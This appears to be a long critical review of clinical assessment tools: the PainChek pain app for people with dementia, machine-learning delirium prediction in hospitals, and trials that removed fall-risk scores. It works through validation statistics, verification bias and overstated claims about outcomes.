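A man with arthritis might lower his brow, close his eyes and part his lips during the scan. If the carer then ticks moaning, guarding and a painful medical condition, he scores 6 points, which is classed as no pain. If the carer also decides that pushing away a washcloth counts as resisting care, he scores 7, which is classed as mild pain. Several of the other items, such as confusion and wandering, are common in people with dementia whether or not they are in pain.

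The manual items can also bring in the user's biases. Brett and Severn, in a 2023 Canadian review of the app, describe a study in which Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander residents had lower total scores than other residents, but the difference disappeared when the researchers used only the facial part. Staff may have overlooked signs in these residents, or the checklist may be poorly suited to how they express pain. Either way, this finding is the best argument in the evidence for automating more of the assessment.

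The facial part of the score also has weaknesses. *Associations between facial expressions and observational pain* found no significant association between the pain score and three of the nine facial signs (raised cheeks, tightened eyelids and pulled lip corners). Raised cheeks and pulled lip corners also occur together in a smile. The study called for human observers to check the facial analysis before it is used for clinical decisions.

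### Validation without a true answer

Researchers have mostly compared PainChek with the Abbey Pain Scale, on which an observer rates six kinds of sign, including vocalisation, facial expression and behavioural change, from 0 to 3. The Abbey is a weak reference standard. Smrke, Milošič and colleagues (2025), in *Pain Cues in People With Dementia*, say that observational pain scales in general have poor or unproven reliability and too little evidence of validity. The choice of the Abbey is also open to dispute, since Brett and Severn read the UK's 2018 guidelines as recommending two other scales instead for people with severe impairment, while Babicova and colleagues read them as supporting the Abbey.

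Comparing PainChek with the Abbey scale is also partly circular, because the developers calibrated PainChek's cut-offs against the Abbey scale and the two tools score many of the same signs. Good agreement shows that PainChek can replace the Abbey scale, but the tools would also give matching results if both scored fear as pain.

Babicova and colleagues found good agreement between PainChek, used by a researcher, and the Abbey scale, used by a nurse, in a British care home (kappa 0.72 over 302 paired assessments). But the assessments came from only 22 residents, all with a painful condition. The nurse had also worked in the home for six years, so the study provides little evidence about assessments by staff who have just met the patient.

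Hoti and colleagues found that the odds of moderate or severe pain were twelve times as high when staff had ticked "distressed". That tick adds a point to the pain score, so some association was guaranteed however large the sample. They acknowledge that the shared items may have inflated their results.

There are better ways to check a pain score, though none is perfect. Smrke and colleagues reviewed 34 studies, some of which compared observed signs with the reports of people who could still describe their pain. Others looked at whether the signs changed after treatment meant to relieve pain. A score that falls more after a painkiller than after a placebo is probably measuring pain, unless the drug also sedates people. PainChek scores rise when residents move, as pain would, but moving a frightened person can produce the same signs.

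### The US nursing-home study

*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison, which included 103 residents with moderate to severe cognitive impairment at five nursing homes in Iowa and New York. Two raters assessed each resident at the same time, at rest and after movement, one with PainChek and the other with the Abbey scale. Neither knew the other's result. Two of the five authors list posts at PainChek, and MedPath's *Psychometric Evaluation of the Electronic Pain Assessment Tool PainChek® Adult* lists the company as sponsor.

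The table adds the confidence intervals and success criteria from *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, a page of PainChek's user guide. "Agreement" is the share of Abbey ratings in a category that PainChek matched. The predictive value is the share of PainChek results in a category that the Abbey rating matched.

| Pain category | Agreement | 95% confidence interval | Goal | Figure that had to beat the goal | Predictive value |
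|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 88.7–96.8% | 85% | Lower limit | 75.5% |
| Mild | 69.1% | 62.0–76.1% | 73% | Lower limit | 89.0% |
| Moderate | 75.0% | 65.4–86.8% | 73% | Estimate itself | 82.8% |
| Severe | 83.3% | 66.7–100% | 73% | Estimate itself | 38.3% |

PainChek missed its goal for mild pain. It met the goals for moderate and severe pain, but under an easier rule that required only the estimate itself to exceed 73%. If the stricter rule had applied to every category, only "no pain" would have passed. The company's public account, PainChek's *us clinical study advancing pain assessment long term care*, calls the tool "valid and reliable", but the user guide reports the missed goal and warns that too few residents had severe pain to be sure how well the app assesses it.

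When PainChek reported severe pain, the rater using the Abbey Pain Scale agreed only 38.3% of the time. Mak and colleagues attribute this to the small number of severe cases. They are probably right, since a few moderate cases scored as severe can outnumber the true ones. Even so, a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor about stronger drugs would be relying on a severe score that the Abbey rater disagreed with more often than not.

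The 75.5% figure for "no pain" means that the Abbey rater saw some pain in about a quarter of the assessments in which PainChek found none. Most of these cases were probably mild, because mild pain was the category PainChek most often failed to match.

PainChek was more consistent than the Abbey scale across repeated assessments, with an ICC of 0.73 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.81) against 0.59 (0.44 to 0.71). The intervals overlap, so the advantage is likely but not certain. The categories were less consistent than the scores, with only 66.7% of repeat assessments giving the same category. Only a quarter of the assessments that were severe the first time were severe again. Pain can change between assessments, and one point can move a resident from moderate to severe. But staff act on the category, so its instability matters more to them than the ICC.

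Each rater used a different tool, so a disagreement could have come from the tool or from the person using it. Telling these causes apart requires two people to use the same tool on the same patient.

### Two raters in London

Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, did this with 63 patients with dementia on six London hospital wards. None of the three lists a post at PainChek. Two trained researchers scored the same patient independently, first at rest and then, for most patients, after movement. The results give four different impressions of how well they agreed:

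| Agreement between two PainChek raters | At rest (60 pairs) | After movement (47 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pain category | 78.3% | 70.2% |
| Cohen's kappa for the category | 0.150 | 0.420 |
| Gwet's coefficient for the category | 0.764 | 0.643 |
| Correlation between total scores | 0.714 | 0.817 |

At rest, the raters chose the same category for 47 of 60 patients, which sounds good. But 85.8% of all their ratings were "none". Two people who handed out "none" that often without looking at the patient would both say "none" in 0.858 × 0.858 = 73.7% of cases. Chance matches on "mild" add about one percentage point, and the other categories add almost nothing. The published kappa implies a chance agreement of 74.5%, slightly below this rough total because the two raters did not use the categories equally often. Kappa is then:

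(78.3 − 74.5) / (100 − 74.5) = 3.8 / 25.5 = 0.15

The raters matched 47 times, when chance alone would have produced about 45 matches. On the scale Sampson and colleagues use, 0.15 means "none to slight" agreement. The confidence interval runs from −0.088 to 0.388, so the raters may have done no better than chance on the categories.

Gwet's coefficient, calculated from the same 60 pairs, is 0.764, or "substantial" agreement. Gwet designed it for data in which one category dominates, where kappa can be very low despite frequent agreement. It has the same form as kappa but uses a different estimate of chance agreement. When nearly every rating is "none", it counts most of the matches as real judgements, and its estimate of chance agreement here is only about 8%.

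Neither assumption is entirely correct. If most of these patients really were comfortable, the raters deserve credit for recognising it, and kappa is too harsh. But agreeing that nearly everyone has no pain is of little use. It matters more whether two raters find pain in the same patients, and the published counts allow a rough answer. Only 17 of the 120 ratings at rest recorded any pain, and 13 of the 60 pairs disagreed. Both raters must therefore have found pain in just two to four patients, while in nine to thirteen others only one rater did. That is poor agreement for a tool meant to detect pain, though it rests on very few cases.

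The choice of statistic even changes which condition looks better. The raters agreed more often at rest, but their kappa was higher after movement, when pain was more common and they were less likely to match on "none" by chance. The abstract names Cohen's kappa as the measure of agreement between raters but then gives 0.714 for patients at rest, which is the correlation between total scores. It doesn't report the actual kappa, which was 0.150.

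The raters ranked patients in a broadly similar order, as the correlation indicates, but they often disagreed about who had crossed the 7-point threshold. The total score may therefore be more useful than the category, for example in tracking one patient from day to day.

Hospital raters also lack some of the knowledge that the app relies on. Six of its items, such as altered sleep and altered routines, require the rater to have known the person for a week. When Sampson and colleagues dropped these items, plain agreement at rest rose to 86.7% and kappa to 0.280. Some of that gain may have come simply from having fewer items, which lowers totals and produces even more ratings of "none".

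### How much pain the app may miss

The researcher who scored a patient with PainChek also used the Abbey scale and PAINAD (Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia). PAINAD rates breathing, vocalisation, facial expression, body language and how easily the person can be consoled, and a score of at least 2 out of 10 counts as pain. At rest, PAINAD found pain in 39.7% of patients and the Abbey scale in 42.9%, while PainChek found it in 14.2% of ratings. After movement, the figures for PAINAD and PainChek were closer, at 51.4% and 33.3%.

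The use of different observers can't explain a gap that large, so it must come mainly from the items and the cut-offs. PAINAD may well raise false alarms in a hospital, where a patient with pneumonia can score points for laboured breathing without being in pain. That explanation works less well for the Abbey scale, because PainChek's cut-offs were supposed to match it. PainChek and the Abbey scale put 60% of patients in the same category, which Sampson and colleagues call substantial agreement. But with this many ratings of "none", chance alone would produce about 53% agreement, so kappa is again roughly 0.15. The trigger threshold of 7 points, set in care homes, is probably too high for hospital patients.

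Asking the patients might have helped to settle it. Sampson and colleagues state that their patients could not report their own pain, although 24 of the 62 with a severity rating had only mild or very mild dementia. Some of them might have been able to answer a simple question about pain, even if illness and missing hearing aids made it difficult.

When the app misses pain, the error is serious because the person can't tell the nurse that the score is wrong. A woman with advanced dementia and an unnoticed hip fracture may cry out, hit the carer who turns her or stop eating, and staff may attribute all of this to dementia. *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* cites a review in which dementia was the diagnosis most often linked to lower painkiller prescribing in long-term care. It also cites Australian data identifying pain in 65.6% of people referred to a specialist service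 for behavioural symptoms. Such symptoms can lead to inappropriate prescribing of antipsychotics, which may quieten the person without treating the pain. A recorded score of "no pain" could make this more likely by giving staff a reason to stop looking for pain.

False alarms also do harm. Resnick, Galik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing the Implementation of the PAIN-CPG-EIT* that both untreated and overtreated pain can impair sleep and daily function and worsen behavioural symptoms. The harm from a false alarm depends on how staff respond. If a nurse re-examines the resident, checks for a full bladder or a pressure sore and perhaps tries paracetamol, a false alarm does little harm, and a risk threshold of 10% would be reasonable. The threshold should be much higher for a strong opioid, which can cause constipation, drowsiness and falls.

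By this reasoning, a "no pain" result should not stop staff from checking the resident again. In the US study, the rater using the Abbey scale found pain in about 25% of the assessments that PainChek scored as "no pain", well above the 10% threshold. A nurse should examine any resident whose behaviour has changed, whatever the app shows.

### The FDA's order of October 2025

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the app for sale in October 2025. Gray, who wrote *PainChek® secures FDA De Novo Clearance with clinical management from Donawa Lifescience* for the firm that managed the US study, describes that study as the basis of the decision. The agency used its De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market and sets rules for later products of the same type. In its order, the FDA (2025) placed such software in Class II, where general rules are not enough and special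 ones apply. Canada had cleared the app in 2020 as a Class I device, its lowest risk class.

The FDA names two harms: a falsely high result could lead to inappropriate treatment, and a falsely low one to untreated pain. Either could come from the software or from a user who makes a mistake or misreads the result. To control these risks, manufacturers must:

- test the software on the intended patients under realistic conditions, and report its accuracy and test-retest reliability against "a relevant clinical reference standard"
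- verify the software, analyse its hazards and document the algorithm in detail
- show that intended users can operate it and interpret its results from the instructions alone
- describe on the label the test results, the patients used in development and the groups for whom the software may not work

The authorisation covers only non-verbal patients with moderate to severe dementia who live in nursing homes, so it doesn't extend to hospital wards like those in London. The order also allows the software only as an adjunct to other assessment. The label must state that the software is "not a stand-alone diagnostic tool" and that users should interpret the result in the context of all available clinical information.

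These limits are sensible, and the accuracy figures support them, but following them is harder on a night shift. The permitted users include certified nursing assistants, who may know a resident's habits very well but have little other clinical information. If an assistant records "no pain" and nobody else examines the resident, the score becomes the only assessment, despite the limits on the label.

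The app also excludes many people who might need it. PainChek's *Introduction* to the user guide rules out the face scan for people whose expressions are affected by a stroke, Parkinson's disease or another condition, and for those with significant mental illness such as severe depression. According to PainChek's *Warnings and Cautions*, a scan can also fail because the resident is agitated or moves too much. After repeated failures, the user should switch to another observational scale or try again later. Pain causes agitation, so the scan may fail most often in the residents who most need an assessment.

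### Whether it leads to better pain treatment

The FDA did not require proof that PainChek improves patients' treatment, and no published trial has shown that it does. In 2023, Brett and Severn found no study that measured whether PainChek improved pain management. The studies they did find each had fewer than 40 participants, and people at the company had funded or conducted them. The later US study was larger but measured only agreement and reliability.

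One randomised trial in a private hospital in Perth, Australia, came close to addressing the question. Its entry in the Australian and New Zealand trial registry (ANZCTR), *Optimising outcomes for frail hospitalised older adults*, describes four groups: usual care, visits from volunteers, PainChek, and both together. The main outcome is frailty, with pain levels and pain treatment among many secondary outcomes. The entry lists a published protocol but no results.

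Even a favourable result would provide little evidence about the face scan. *Digital Pain Assessment* (2026) surveyed 96 patients from the PainChek wards, and over 90% thought the app was a positive addition. But all the participants could describe their own pain, so the nurses entered their numerical ratings instead of using the 42-item score. The trial also had only one ward in each of its four groups, so differences in staff or patients could explain why one ward did better.

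PainChek reports benefits from ordinary use of its app. Its *Living With dementia* cites a 27% reduction in dependency scores in a government-funded Scottish pilot, and its *PCK Quarterly update* mentions fewer falls and lower use of antipsychotics and painkillers. None of these results comes from a randomised comparison, and dependency scores don't measure pain. Lower use of painkillers is especially hard to interpret, since it could mean that staff stopped giving them to people who didn't need them or that the app missed people who did. *Care professionals' perceptions of the use of PainChek®* (Nyangu, Dunham and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 28 care-home staff in Scotland who had used the app. Their opinions can show whether the app is practical, but not whether it reduces residents' pain.

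A convincing trial would randomly assign many nursing homes to PainChek or a paper scale, with the same training and treatment plan in both groups. Assessors who didn't know which tool a home used would rate residents' pain on a third scale, and researchers would record the use of painkillers and antipsychotics, along with side effects. If PainChek itself were used to measure the outcome, staff who had merely become less inclined to tick boxes would appear to have relieved pain.

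## Delirium prediction in hospital wards

Delirium is easier to verify than pain, because a trained examiner can test for it at the bedside against written criteria. The sudden confusion makes some patients agitated and others quiet and drowsy, and staff more easily overlook the quiet ones. Franceschini, Valentini and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool*, link delirium to higher risks of death, dementia and a move into institutional care. They report that drugs do little to treat it, but that hospitals could prevent 30% to 40% of cases by getting patients out of bed early, giving them enough fluids, protecting their sleep and making sure they have their glasses and hearing aids.

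The Confusion Assessment Method (CAM) is a widely used bedside check for delirium. *Daily Automated Prediction of Delirium Risk in Hospitalized Patients* (Shaw, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lists its criteria: a change in thinking that started suddenly and fluctuates, inattention, and either disorganised thinking or an altered level of consciousness. A man who was lucid before his hip operation, and who now loses track of a simple question and dozes off halfway through his answer, meets the criteria. A woman whose memory has been failing for years does not meet them if she follows a conversation as well as she did last month.

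The Confusion Assessment Method (CAM) is a good reference standard when trained staff use it, but it only detects delirium that is present during the visit. A patient who is clear-headed at ten in the morning may be delirious that night, so a single negative result doesn't rule out delirium.

### How the Mount Sinai model works

Since 2016, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York has had a team that finds and treats patients who already have delirium. At first, the team had only enough staff to give each eligible patient aged 60 or over, outside intensive care, one CAM examination per stay. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes software that the team has used since February 2023 to decide whom to examine first.

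The software first collects the notes that nurses and doctors wrote over a twelve-hour period. It counts words and word pairs that were common in the notes of delirious patients and that clinical experts considered relevant. A random forest, a method that combines the results of many decision trees, turns these counts into a text score. A second random forest combines the text score with laboratory results, vital signs, heart tracings and other data from the record to give each patient a new risk value between 0 and 1 every day.

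A value of 0.55 or more appears in peach on the patient list, and a lower one in green. A peach value moves the patient up the team's list for a CAM examination but doesn't trigger any treatment. After the examination, the software pauses scoring for that patient for five days.

A value of 0.55 corresponds to a delirium risk of about 6%, not 55%, if the values are accurate for the data the software learned from. Only about 5% of patients in the development data had delirium, and the developers left out most of the others so that the software would learn from equal numbers with and without it. Among real patients, the odds at the threshold are therefore (0.55/0.45) × (0.05/0.95) = 0.064. On this estimate, the threshold rule implies that the team treats one missed case as about as bad as 16 false alarms. The conversion is rough because Friedman and colleagues report no calibration. They also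 give no reason for choosing 0.55.

The most informative input was whether the patient knew who and where they were and what day it was, closely followed by the text score. The software therefore probably recognises a lot of delirium that a nurse has already partly noticed. Shaw and colleagues measured how much this can matter in a daily model they had built from the records of 23,006 patients at a Boston hospital. Its AUROC was 0.92 for all patients, but only 0.82 for those who were not currently delirious and 0.80 for those with no earlier positive CAM. Recognising existing delirium is still useful at Mount Sinai, where the team's job is to treat it. A hospital that wanted to prevent delirium would need the figures for these last two groups, which Friedman and colleagues don't report.

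### Accuracy in live use

The live evaluation covered 19,615 admissions over 13 months from March 2023. Friedman and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94, a sensitivity of 83%, a specificity of 90% and an F1 score of 0.31. The F1 score combines sensitivity with PPV:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

A sensitivity of 83% and an F1 of 0.31 imply a PPV of about 19%, which matches the paper's table of results. For every flagged patient who had delirium, just over four flagged patients did not.

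At the published rates, the score would flag about 2,340 admissions, or six a day across the hospital. One of the six would be a true case, and the team would visit the other five unnecessarily. That may well be tolerable when a flag leads only to a short examination.

Patients with green values face a less visible risk, because the team can examine only a limited number of people and moving one patient up the list moves another down. According to the supplement by Friedman and colleagues, only 3,031 of the 19,615 admissions included a CAM examination. Some of the patients the team did not check in the other 16,584 admissions may have been quiet and drowsy, with little in their notes to raise the score.

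The missing examinations also distort the accuracy figures, which are consistent with each other only if the researchers counted unexamined patients as free of delirium. If the software flagged 83% of the 519 cases the team found and 10% of the other 19,096 admissions, it raised 431 true alarms and about 1,910 false ones. This gives a PPV of 18%, close to the published 19%. If the researchers had calculated the same sensitivity and specificity from the 3,031 examined admissions alone, the PPV would have been about 63%.

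Software usually does worse in live use than on its developers' own data, but this model seemed to do much better:

| | Test on stored records | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 4,638 | 19,615 |
| Admissions with a CAM examination | All | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 83% |
| Specificity | 76% | 90% |
| PPV | 14% | 19% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The change in who was examined could account for much of this improvement. In live use, patients with low values were less likely to be examined, and unexamined patients were counted as not having delirium. If just 2% of them had delirium and the software had flagged none of those cases, there would be 332 more missed cases and the sensitivity would be 51%. Delirious patients who were flagged but never examined were counted as false alarms, so the true PPV may be higher than 19%. The figures from the stored records are worse but more trustworthy,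 because every patient in that test had been examined.

### A study in which nurses screened everyone

Jauk, Kramer and colleagues (2024) largely avoided this problem in *Machine learning-based delirium prediction in surgical in-patients*, a study at the University Hospital Graz in Austria. For three months, nurses in three surgical departments completed the Delirium Observation Screening (DOS) scale twice a day for every adult patient, from admission until three days after surgery. A score of 3 or more counted as delirium. Meanwhile, a tool predicted delirium from diagnoses, laboratory results, nursing assessments and other routine data. Staff could not see its predictions. Some of the researchers list positions at Predicting Health, the company that provides the tool.

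By the DOS scale, 103 of the 738 patients had delirium. The tool flagged 85 of them and missed 18, and it raised 172 false alarms. These counts also show what the researchers would have seen if the nurses had screened only the flagged patients:

| | Nurses screened everyone | If they had screened only flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients screened | 738 | 257 |
| Cases found | 103 | 85 |
| Share of screened patients with delirium | 14.0% | 33.1% |
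| Apparent sensitivity | 82.5% | 100% |
| Apparent specificity | 72.9% | 73.7% |

The detection rate would have more than doubled, although the nurses would have found 18 fewer cases. The tool would also have appeared to miss no cases, because undiscovered cases aren't counted as misses, a problem statisticians call verification bias.

A hospital can correct for it without examining everyone by also checking a random sample of unflagged patients. In Graz, 18 of the 481 unflagged patients (3.7%) had delirium. The published Mount Sinai figures imply a rate of 0.5%. Examining 500 randomly chosen patients with green values would show which rate is closer to New York's. The team would find about 2 or 3 cases at the lower rate and about 18 at the higher one.

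Routine records can't replace these examinations. Only 16 of the 103 patients in Graz had delirium recorded as a discharge diagnosis or in a discharge letter. The nurses' screening was also incomplete. Seven patients with negative DOS results had delirium in their records, in most cases because it began after the screening had stopped. The tool had flagged five of these seven. Jauk and colleagues used the prediction from the second evening in hospital, so the tool may also have flagged some patients who were already delirious.

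The tool was better at ranking patients than at estimating their risk. Jauk and colleagues report scaled Brier scores of −0.071 in vascular surgery and −0.160 in orthopaedic surgery. A negative score means that the predicted risks had larger errors than giving every patient the same average risk would have had. Yet the orthopaedic AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.898. A nurse in those departments could reasonably have used the tool to decide whom to see first, but should not have given a family a figure such as 40% for the patient's risk.

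The tool also flagged many more patients than planned. The developers had set the cut-offs to flag 15%, but it flagged 35% in this study. In the later study by Franceschini and colleagues, it flagged 638 of 2,002 trauma patients (32%) at the same hospital. Those flagged included 165 of the 189 patients counted as having delirium, and the other 473 were false alarms.

The 87% sensitivity is less reliable than the earlier 82.5%, because the researchers identified cases from records rather than by systematic screening. They also counted 21 patients as cases solely because of delirium during an earlier stay, and the tool automatically gives such patients its highest risk rating. Without these 21 patients, sensitivity is 86%. Some false alarms may have been real cases that nobody recorded. Nurses gave every patient the 4AT, a short bedside test, on the day of admission, and 67 of the 120 patients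 whose results suggested delirium were not among the 189 cases.

Franceschini and colleagues suggest that a rising number of false alarms could be a sign of success if staff are preventing delirium in flagged patients. That is possible, but without a comparison group, any number of false alarms could be explained this way. They also warn of alert fatigue and doubt that a ward could provide preventive care for a third of its patients. A PPV that is acceptable for a short examination may therefore be too low for a prevention programme that takes staff time every day.

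### The fourfold rise in detection

Mount Sinai's best-known result is the increase in detected delirium. Friedman and colleagues compared March 2018 to March 2019, before the hospital used any version of the software, with March 2023 to March 2024. The median monthly share of CAM examinations that were positive for delirium rose from 4.42% to 17.17%. Mount Sinai's *AI Model Improves Delirium Prediction, Leading to Better Health Outcomes* reported a "400 percent increase in identified cases", but the rate nearly quadrupled, which is an increase of about 290%. The number of cases rose 2.8-fold, from 184 in 3,992 assessed admissions to 519 in 3,031.

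Part of the higher rate comes from selection, as in the Graz example. Before the software, the team aimed to examine every eligible patient once, and afterwards it examined high-risk patients first. But selection among the same patients could not have produced 335 additional cases, so something else must also have changed.

The later team probably had many more patients to choose from, though the reason is unclear. Friedman and colleagues write that the earlier team examined all eligible patients, which would mean 3,992 admissions in 13 months. In a later period of the same length, the software scored 19,615 admissions. Either the number of eligible patients had grown about fivefold, the earlier team had not reached everyone, or the two counts use different criteria.

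The software seems to have helped the team use its time well. The team examined 3,031 patients and found 519 cases of delirium. If delirium was as common as in the earlier period, examining the same number of patients at random would have found about 140. The gain is large even if other changes explain some of it. But at the earlier rate, the 19,615 admissions would have included about 900 cases, so the team may have missed hundreds. The true total could be higher still, since a single examination misses delirium that develops later in the stay.

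The two periods were five years apart, and the patients examined in them differed. Their median stay rose from 6.8 to 13.1 days, which allowed more time for delirium to develop and for the team to examine them again. The share of surgical patients fell from 51% to 39%. The median score on the Elixhauser index, which summarises a patient's other illnesses, rose from 15 to 24.

The rise in illness was probably also a result of selection, because the team was examining the sicker patients. The median Elixhauser score among all 19,615 admissions in the later period was only 12, so the hospital's patients in general had not become sicker. Friedman and colleagues adjusted the comparison for age, sex, ethnicity, dementia, other illnesses and whether the patient had come for surgery, but not for length of stay. They also could not adjust for everything the software had used to choose patients, such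 as a nurse's note that someone seemed confused.

*AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a later test of the software at a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside, which belongs to the same health system. Without retraining, the software reached an AUROC of 0.91 and a PPV of 25.9% over 9,020 admissions. This is encouraging because models often perform worse at new sites. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* cites an intensive-care model whose AUROC fell from about 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.78 on outside data.

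The delirium detection rate at Morningside rose from 9.23% to 19.59%. Yesil describes this as catching twice as many cases, but if the rate is a share of examinations, much of the rise could come from examining patients who were more likely to have delirium. The study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

### Sedatives and antipsychotics

The claim of "better health outcomes" in Mount Sinai's announcement rests largely on drug doses. Benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, can cause delirium, and antipsychotics carry a warning of an increased risk of death in older people with dementia. The table shows what patients received in each period. Doses are medians among the patients who got the drug, in milligrams per hospital day. Benzodiazepine doses are given as the equivalent dose of diazepam, and opiate doses as the equivalent dose of intravenous morphine.

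| Drug | Patients receiving it, before | After | Daily dose, before | After | p-value for dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzodiazepines | 21.3% | 44.6% | 1.60 | 0.93 | <0.001 |
| Olanzapine | 0.8% | 5.3% | 2.50 | 1.09 | <0.001 |
| Haloperidol | 8.8% | 16.4% | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Quetiapine | 5.4% | 12.2% | 9.64 | 8.44 | 0.13 |
| Risperidone | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Opiates | 61.7% | 66.1% | 4.80 | 3.87 | 0.12 |

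Only the doses of benzodiazepines and olanzapine fell significantly. Friedman and colleagues wrongly add haloperidol to this list in their discussion. The share of patients receiving each drug in the table rose, and the share on benzodiazepines more than doubled. Multiplying the benzodiazepine share by the median dose gives a rough average of 0.34 mg a day per examined patient before the software and 0.41 mg after. Mount Sinai nevertheless credits the software with "reducing the use" of potentially inappropriate drugs.

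Longer stays may account for much of the fall in daily doses. A patient who receives a total of 10 mg of diazepam averages 1.4 mg a day over a 7-day stay but 0.8 mg a day over a 13-day stay. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the patients examined later had more pain, anxiety and agitation, so more of them needed drugs while the team worked to keep doses low. They call this explanation speculative. It is reasonable, but the data are not good evidence that the software made prescribing safer.

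### The Ontario trial

*Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 29 studies and rates only 8 at low risk of bias. Twelve studies reported an AUROC or similar measure from external data, and three used decision curve analysis, which measures net benefit. More complex models did not consistently perform better than simple ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm is ready for routine adoption.

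A large randomised trial in Ontario, AI Models (AIM) to Prevent Delirium, could show whether acting on a score prevents delirium. Unity Health Toronto, the hospital network where the trial's research group is based, says the trial covers 13 hospital sites and about 15,000 patients and runs until 31 March 2027. The model uses ten routinely available facts, such as age, medical conditions and common laboratory results, so that hospitals without advanced computer systems can use it. Staff focus prevention on the patients at highest risk, attending to their underlying illness, nutrition, sleep and mental state. Teams at the participating hospitals spent a year working out how to fit this into their routines.

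Unity Health Toronto gives the model's accuracy as 70%. If that means the share of patients classified correctly, flagging nobody would be more accurate, because the network estimates that delirium affects about one in four adults in hospital. The figure may instead be an AUROC of 0.70, which would be well below the results from New York and Graz. A weaker model could still do more good than a better one if the care that follows its predictions is effective.

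The announcement does not state the primary outcome or whether the trial randomises patients, wards or whole hospitals. If it randomises individual patients, a trial of 15,000 would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in delirium from 25% to 23%. Randomising 13 hospitals would make a small effect much harder to detect, because patients in the same hospital share staff and care practices. Randomising individuals has a drawback too, because nurses who learn to prevent delirium in flagged patients may start doing the same for everyone on the ward.

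The choice of outcome could reverse the result. If researchers count delirium from ordinary records, hospitals using the model could appear to have more of it even if they had prevented some, because staff who look harder for delirium will record more of it. To avoid this, assessors who don't know which patients belong to which group would have to examine both groups in the same way, whatever the patients' scores. Deaths, length of stay and discharge to a care home are less open to this problem, but they depend on many things besides delirium.

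A clear benefit would justify using the model together with its prevention programme. As with frailty scores, it would show what the model contributed only if the comparison group had the same help with prevention. Hospitals that already use a score could study its contribution by switching it off on randomly chosen wards, as researchers have done with fall-risk scores. Veeva's *Using EMR Data and AI to Develop a Passive Digital Marker* describes a smaller American trial that isolates the alert's effect more directly by randomly assigning patients to have an alert in their record or not. With 60 participants, the trial could detect only a very large effect on delirium.

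Hospitals could also examine every older patient. In Penn State's *READI-SET-GO*, a project planned for six wards at three hospitals, nurses would do this daily with a very short version of the CAM. A new ward would start every six months so that researchers could compare wards before and after the change. If daily checks prove affordable, hospitals will have less need to use software to decide whom to examine. They might still want a score to identify patients who need preventive care before any confusion begins. The Boston model's AUROC of 0.80 is a better guide to how well such a score would perform than Mount Sinai's 0.94.

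## Fall-risk scores and the advice to stop using them

A patient with delirium may climb out of bed, forgetting that he can't walk unaided, and fall. To prevent such accidents, many hospitals have nurses score every patient's risk of falling. Nurses usually calculate these scores by hand, but developers are now building software that calculates them from the patient's record. Researchers have tested the hand-calculated scores by having some hospitals stop using them and counting the falls.

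### How a ward score works

*Hospital Fall Prevention*, a 2013 review of prevention programmes, found that 43 studies (83%) used a risk assessment to decide which precautions a patient should get. The published tool they used most often was the Morse Fall Scale. More than half used a tool with no known record of reliability or validity.

On the Morse scale, a nurse gives 25 points for a recent fall, 15 for having more than one diagnosis and 20 for a drip. A stick or walking frame adds 15, and holding on to furniture adds 30. An unsteady walk adds 10 or 20, and patients who overestimate what they can do get 15. A total of 45 or more commonly counts as high risk. A woman with heart failure and diabetes who walks with a frame scores 30, but if she also fell last month she scores 55 and crosses the threshold. Other tools add points for sedatives, dizziness or frequent trips to the toilet.

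Hospitals had good reasons to want such a tool. Barker, Morello and colleagues (2016), in *6-PACK programme to decrease fall injuries in acute hospitals*, put the number of falls in UK hospitals at up to 250,000 a year, with more than 1,000 fractures. Health services adopted falls as a measure of hospital quality, and American hospitals receive no payment for treating serious injuries from falls on their wards. A score was meant to direct scarce staff time to the patients who needed it most, and a completed form was easy to audit. However, in 1,381 American hospitals, injuries from falls did not change significantly after the payment rule came in, although hospital infections declined.

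### Trials that removed the score

In *Falls risk score removal does not impact inpatient falls* (2020), Jellett, Williams and colleagues tested removing the score on 20 wards over ten months. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts with the score and groups of wards drop it on different dates, in random order. Nurses stopped filling in the score but still assessed each patient's risk factors and chose precautions.

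The fall rate without the score was 0.84 times the rate with it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.67 to 1.05, so the data are compatible with anything from a third fewer falls to 5% more. Staff reported saving 36 seconds of paperwork per patient, or ten hours for every 1,000 patients. The effect on serious injuries is very uncertain, since the interval ran from about a quarter of the rate with the score to three times that rate.

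In *Divesting from a Scored Hospital Fall Risk Assessment Tool (FRAT)*, Morris, Haines and colleagues reported in 2021 on a later, larger trial in ten Australian private hospitals. Five hospitals, chosen at random, stopped using a ten-point score, while the other five kept it. Staff without the score still had a list of possible precautions but used clinical reasoning to choose among them. Over three months and 123,176 bed days, there were 3.11 falls per 1,000 bed days without the score and 3.84 with it.

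This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a change makes things worse by more than an agreed margin. A group of stakeholders had set the margin at 2 extra falls per 1,000 bed days. This was generous, since it would have allowed a rise of about half in hospitals with so few falls. But removal also met a stricter margin of 1, because the confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.25 fewer falls to 0.57 more.

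It is less certain that removing the score *reduced* falls. After adjusting for each hospital's earlier fall rate, Morris and colleagues found a rate ratio of 0.78, with an interval of 0.64 to 0.95. Without the adjustment, the interval was 0.54 to 1.22, which includes no effect. Patients were also younger at the hospitals that dropped the score (about 61 years, averaging the published mean ages) than at those that kept it (about 68), and older patients fall more often. The researchers had no data on individual patients to correct for this.

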